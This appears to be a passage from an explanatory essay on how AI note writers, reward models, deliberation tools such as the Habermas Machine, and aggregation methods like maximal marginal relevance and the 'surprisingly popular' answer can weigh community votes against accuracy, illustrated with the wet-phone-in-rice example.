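*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that X's team now runs and that uses this kind of training. One of its two writing models is a version of the language model Grok trained further on Community Notes data. Another trained model predicts whether raters will find a draft helpful, and the system discards weak drafts. In June 2026 this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed, but used only 22% of contributors' ratings. For each rating used, X showed nearly four times as many notes from this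 writer as from all other writers combined.

Part of this efficiency comes from a model that predicts which notes will fail and deletes them, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time but gives the first few raters a lot of influence, like early downvoters on Reddit.

The results also don't show how much the training helped. The system picks posts that are likely to earn a note, and its second writing model is an ordinary Grok with a longer prompt, so some of the success may not come from the training. A note counts as successful when raters approve it, which is also what the training rewards, so the figures are weak evidence of accuracy.

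### How well do AI writers do without this training?

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months. It used existing models with web search, and only one of its filters was trained on Community Notes ratings. Li and Bakker compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and centrist raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When people rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time and rated the AI note higher in 54% of the remaining cases. The advantage is modest, but it shows that a model can write notes people like without learning from votes directly.

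Raters marked the AI notes as unnecessary more often (37% compared with 26%), often because the writer had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. Google's AI Overviews made a similar mistake when they advised people to put glue on pizza.

The R Street Institute found a larger gap across the whole program. From September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. This comparison is less fair because AI writers choose from posts that users have flagged, while people can write about anything.

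Indicator, a news site, reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. If these contributors rely on similar models and search results, they are likely to make the same mistakes. Human notes still add coverage. Miller and colleagues found that 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI-proposed note.

People can also give a model feedback in words, which contain more information than a vote. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which AI drafts and then revises using raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,146 versions of these notes. Revision made them more helpful on average, and suggestions about sources were among the most likely to be adopted. But only 1.8% of the collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of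 AI-only notes and 9.0% of human notes.

A shortage of ratings seems to be a major reason. Half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters across all versions combined. Each revision starts with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

### Keeping groups apart in a reward model

An ordinary reward model learns one score for each text, which hides who liked it. A developer can instead train it to predict each group's approval separately, then choose how to combine the predictions. Take items A and B from the earlier example, with groups of 800 and 200 people, and add a third item:

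| | Group 1 | Group 2 | All voters | Product of the rates | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 | 10% |
| Item B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 | 65% |
| Item C | 95% | 50% | 86% | 0.48 | 50% |

Combining all voters ranks B last. Ranking by the product puts C first and A last, while ranking by the lower rate puts B first. The best rule depends on how much weight the less satisfied group should have, which can't be determined from the votes.

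The developer also needs to know which group each voter belongs to. Community Notes infers this from people's past ratings, but Reddit doesn't publish who cast which vote. A developer without that data could treat each subreddit as a group, although its members may disagree with each other as much as with people outside it.

Another problem is that these rules compare how strongly different people approve. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note that people could gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike something. Their system, the Habermas Machine, uses rankings instead.

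### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind researchers named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people reach agreement through discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on groups, usually of five people, discussing questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

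Each group member writes a private opinion. One model drafts possible group statements from these opinions, and a second predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system then runs a simulated election using the Schulze method, in which a statement wins if it beats every other one head-to-head. Near-identical drafts can't split the vote under this method.

According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the system runs this election on 16 drafts at a time and keeps only the winner. It repeats this until it has four statements, which the members then rank themselves. The members write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system uses these to generate new statements for another vote.

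The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Group members preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, though they could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The machine's statements were longer, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length.

Discussion through the machine also brought opinions closer together. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points, such as from a 60–40 split to 64–36. The lead did not change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions.

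Minority views kept their influence on average. Minorities made up 29% of the people in divided groups, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* notes that these are averages, so the minority in a particular group could still have little influence.

Other critics question the goal. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then treated agreement as evidence of success. That criticism is fair for the opinion shifts, but outside judges also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators'. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system gives people a secondary role in deliberation. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, raises concerns about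 what kind of agreement a machine can produce and whether that agreement is morally inclusive.

For factual questions, the main limitation is that the machine doesn't check claims. If five people all believe that rice will save a wet phone, it may write a clear statement recommending rice. Applying it to an existing Reddit thread would also remove the step in which people criticize the draft, and that step increased the minority's weight.

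### Choosing comments that differ

In retrieval, a system can look for comments that are relevant but unlike the ones it already has. Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed a simple version in 1998, called maximal marginal relevance. The system adds one comment at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

λ · relevance − (1 − λ) · similarity to the closest comment already chosen

where λ sets how much relevance matters compared with variety. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and the system has already chosen a comment recommending rice:

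| Next comment | Relevance | Similarity to the rice comment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another one recommending rice | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00 |
| Rice does no good | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Charging a wet phone can start a fire | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.20 |

The system takes the battery warning next, whereas the next comment by score might be another one about rice. But the formula favours odd claims. A comment that phones dry faster under a full moon, with a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1, would have a value of 0.25 and rank ahead of the warning. Similarity measures can also miss disagreement, because "rice works" and "rice doesn't work" share most of their words.

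Another approach gives each view space in proportion to its support. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a method that writes several statements instead of one consensus text. To produce k statements for n people, the method finds a statement with strong support, sets aside the n/k people who support it most, and repeats with everyone else.

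The same idea could guide the choice of comments. If ten were chosen from the thread with 70 comments for rice, 20 against it and 10 battery warnings, seven would support rice, two would oppose it and one would warn about the battery. If only three were chosen, two would support rice and one would oppose it, leaving out the battery warning. Proportional selection is therefore better for showing what people think, but it can miss a rare, important warning that selecting for variety would be more likely to include.

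### Comparing votes from the same people

A system that uses votes can correct for the advantage of early comments. Counterfactual Voting Adjustment does this for Stack Exchange with a statistical model, while Li and Bakker used a simpler method. In their test on X, people usually posted their notes before the AI writer did, so the human notes had more time to collect ratings. X showed 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI notes.

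The researchers then recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes now scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. A higher share also qualified to be shown, but that difference was not statistically significant.

This method removes differences in who rated each note, but not every effect of timing. Reading one note first may change how someone judges the second. The method also uses few of the available ratings. Li and Bakker kept 13,721 of 108,169, about 13%. Many Reddit threads would have too few shared voters, and only Reddit can identify them.

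### The surprisingly popular answer

None of these corrections helps if most voters sincerely believe a wrong answer. Drazen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method for such cases in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017). People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

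Suppose that 100 people choose between rice and moving air, and that moving air is right:

| People's own answer | Number of people | Average prediction of the share choosing rice |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 65 | 85% |
| Moving air | 35 | 75% |
| Everyone | 100 | 81.5% |

Rice wins a majority vote by 65% to 35%. The method chooses moving air instead, because it received 35% of the votes when people expected 18.5%.

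This works because people who know that rice does no good often also know that many others believe it helps, while those who believe it have less reason to expect disagreement. Both groups' predictions of how others will answer therefore add information that the votes alone lack. Prelec and colleagues tested the method on topics such as state capitals and skin lesions, and it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

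The "surprisingly popular" method, which chooses the answer that more people give than the group predicted, can fail when people underestimate how common a false belief is. Suppose that three people in 100 think phones dry faster under a full moon. The other 97 expect 1% to agree with this, and the three believers expect 20%. The average prediction is 1.57%, but 3% actually agree, so the method chooses the false belief.

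Ordinary votes lack the necessary data because Reddit and Stack Exchange don't ask voters what they expect others to choose, and researchers can't recover those predictions from the score. A site could ask a small sample of readers what they would choose and what they expect others to choose, but it would have to ask before they saw any votes, since a visible score would influence both answers.

### Checking claims outside the crowd

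A system can also check a popular claim against other sources. *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* (Zhou, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes MUSE, a system that does this for social media posts. It turns a post into search queries, removes irrelevant pages, and ranks the rest by ratings of their publishers' accuracy and bias. It then looks for evidence, starting with the best-rated publishers, until it finds two pages that refute the post or runs out of credible ones. A language model then writes a correction with links to the sources.

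Ten people with fact-checking experience compared MUSE with Community Notes on 247 posts, without knowing who or what had written each response:

| | Mean quality out of 10 | Responses with entirely factual text |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, using GPT-4 | 8.1 | 74% |
| Highly rated Community Notes | 6.3 | 59% |
| GPT-4 alone | 5.9 | 45% |

MUSE did this in about two minutes per response, using only pages published before the post appeared. People wrote their notes an average of 14 hours after the post. Searching also improved the references. In a later test, 43% of references from the newer GPT-5.5 without MUSE were unreachable or didn't support the claim, compared with 2% for MUSE.

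The comparison probably makes the notes on X look somewhat worse than they are. "Highly rated" meant a helpfulness score of at least 0.35, but X's threshold for showing a note was 0.40, so the group could include notes that scored too low to appear. The experts also judged how comprehensive each response was, which favours longer texts, and X limits the length of notes.

The test also gives little evidence on how MUSE handles true posts, because only about seven of the posts (3%) were fully accurate. MUSE stops searching once it finds two refutations, so it could reject a true claim if both are wrong. Publisher ratings can't prevent this entirely, because a generally reliable magazine may still give wrong advice, such as recommending rice.

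In a separate test with 988 people, MUSE's corrections raised participants' belief that false posts were misleading from 4.5 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Neither MUSE nor the human notes significantly changed people's intention to share the posts. Li and Bakker's live results also suggest a smaller advantage for AI notes than the expert scores do, but those results measure what raters like rather than accuracy.

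Outside checks work best on questions with good published sources. They are less useful for a rare printer fault that only a few Reddit users have described, or for finding out how people feel about a new tax.

### Keeping counts and experience separate in the answer

When the system writes its answer, it can give the sources of its claims instead of turning them all into advice. Suppose that the phone's manufacturer advises against rice. An answer to the wet-phone question could then be:

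"In one discussion on a phone subreddit, 70 of 100 commenters recommended rice for drying a wet phone. One person's phone worked after a night in rice, while another's failed a month later. The manufacturer advises against using rice."

This distinguishes between a count of opinions, two personal experiences and an outside source. It also names the community, which matters when the right answer depends on the country, as with tax questions.

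The system should count people instead of comments, so that someone who repeats a point five times counts once. If a separate program does the counting, it can also group comments that make the same point before the model reads them, which should reduce the effect of repetition that Schuster and colleagues found.

Because these steps make answers longer, an answer should start with the manufacturer's advice if the user asked what to do, and with the vote count if they asked what people think.

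### When popularity is enough

Popularity ranking is much cheaper than any of these methods because the votes already exist, so using them to decide what to check first would cost almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues put the cost of MUSE at about $0.20 per post. At that price, checking the nearly three billion posts and comments that Reddit users wrote in 2022 would cost about $590 million.

A developer could also use votes to remove some junk, by dropping comments with negative scores and then choosing among the rest without using the score. This would lose some good comments that had an unlucky early downvote, but would keep the technician's comment.

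For questions of taste, popularity may be close to what the reader wants. If someone asks for a funny joke about wet phones, a system can't check an outside source to find the right one. As with the songs in the music experiments, luck may have put the most popular joke ahead of others that people would like just as much. The system can therefore offer several popular jokes without claiming that the one with the most votes is the funniest.
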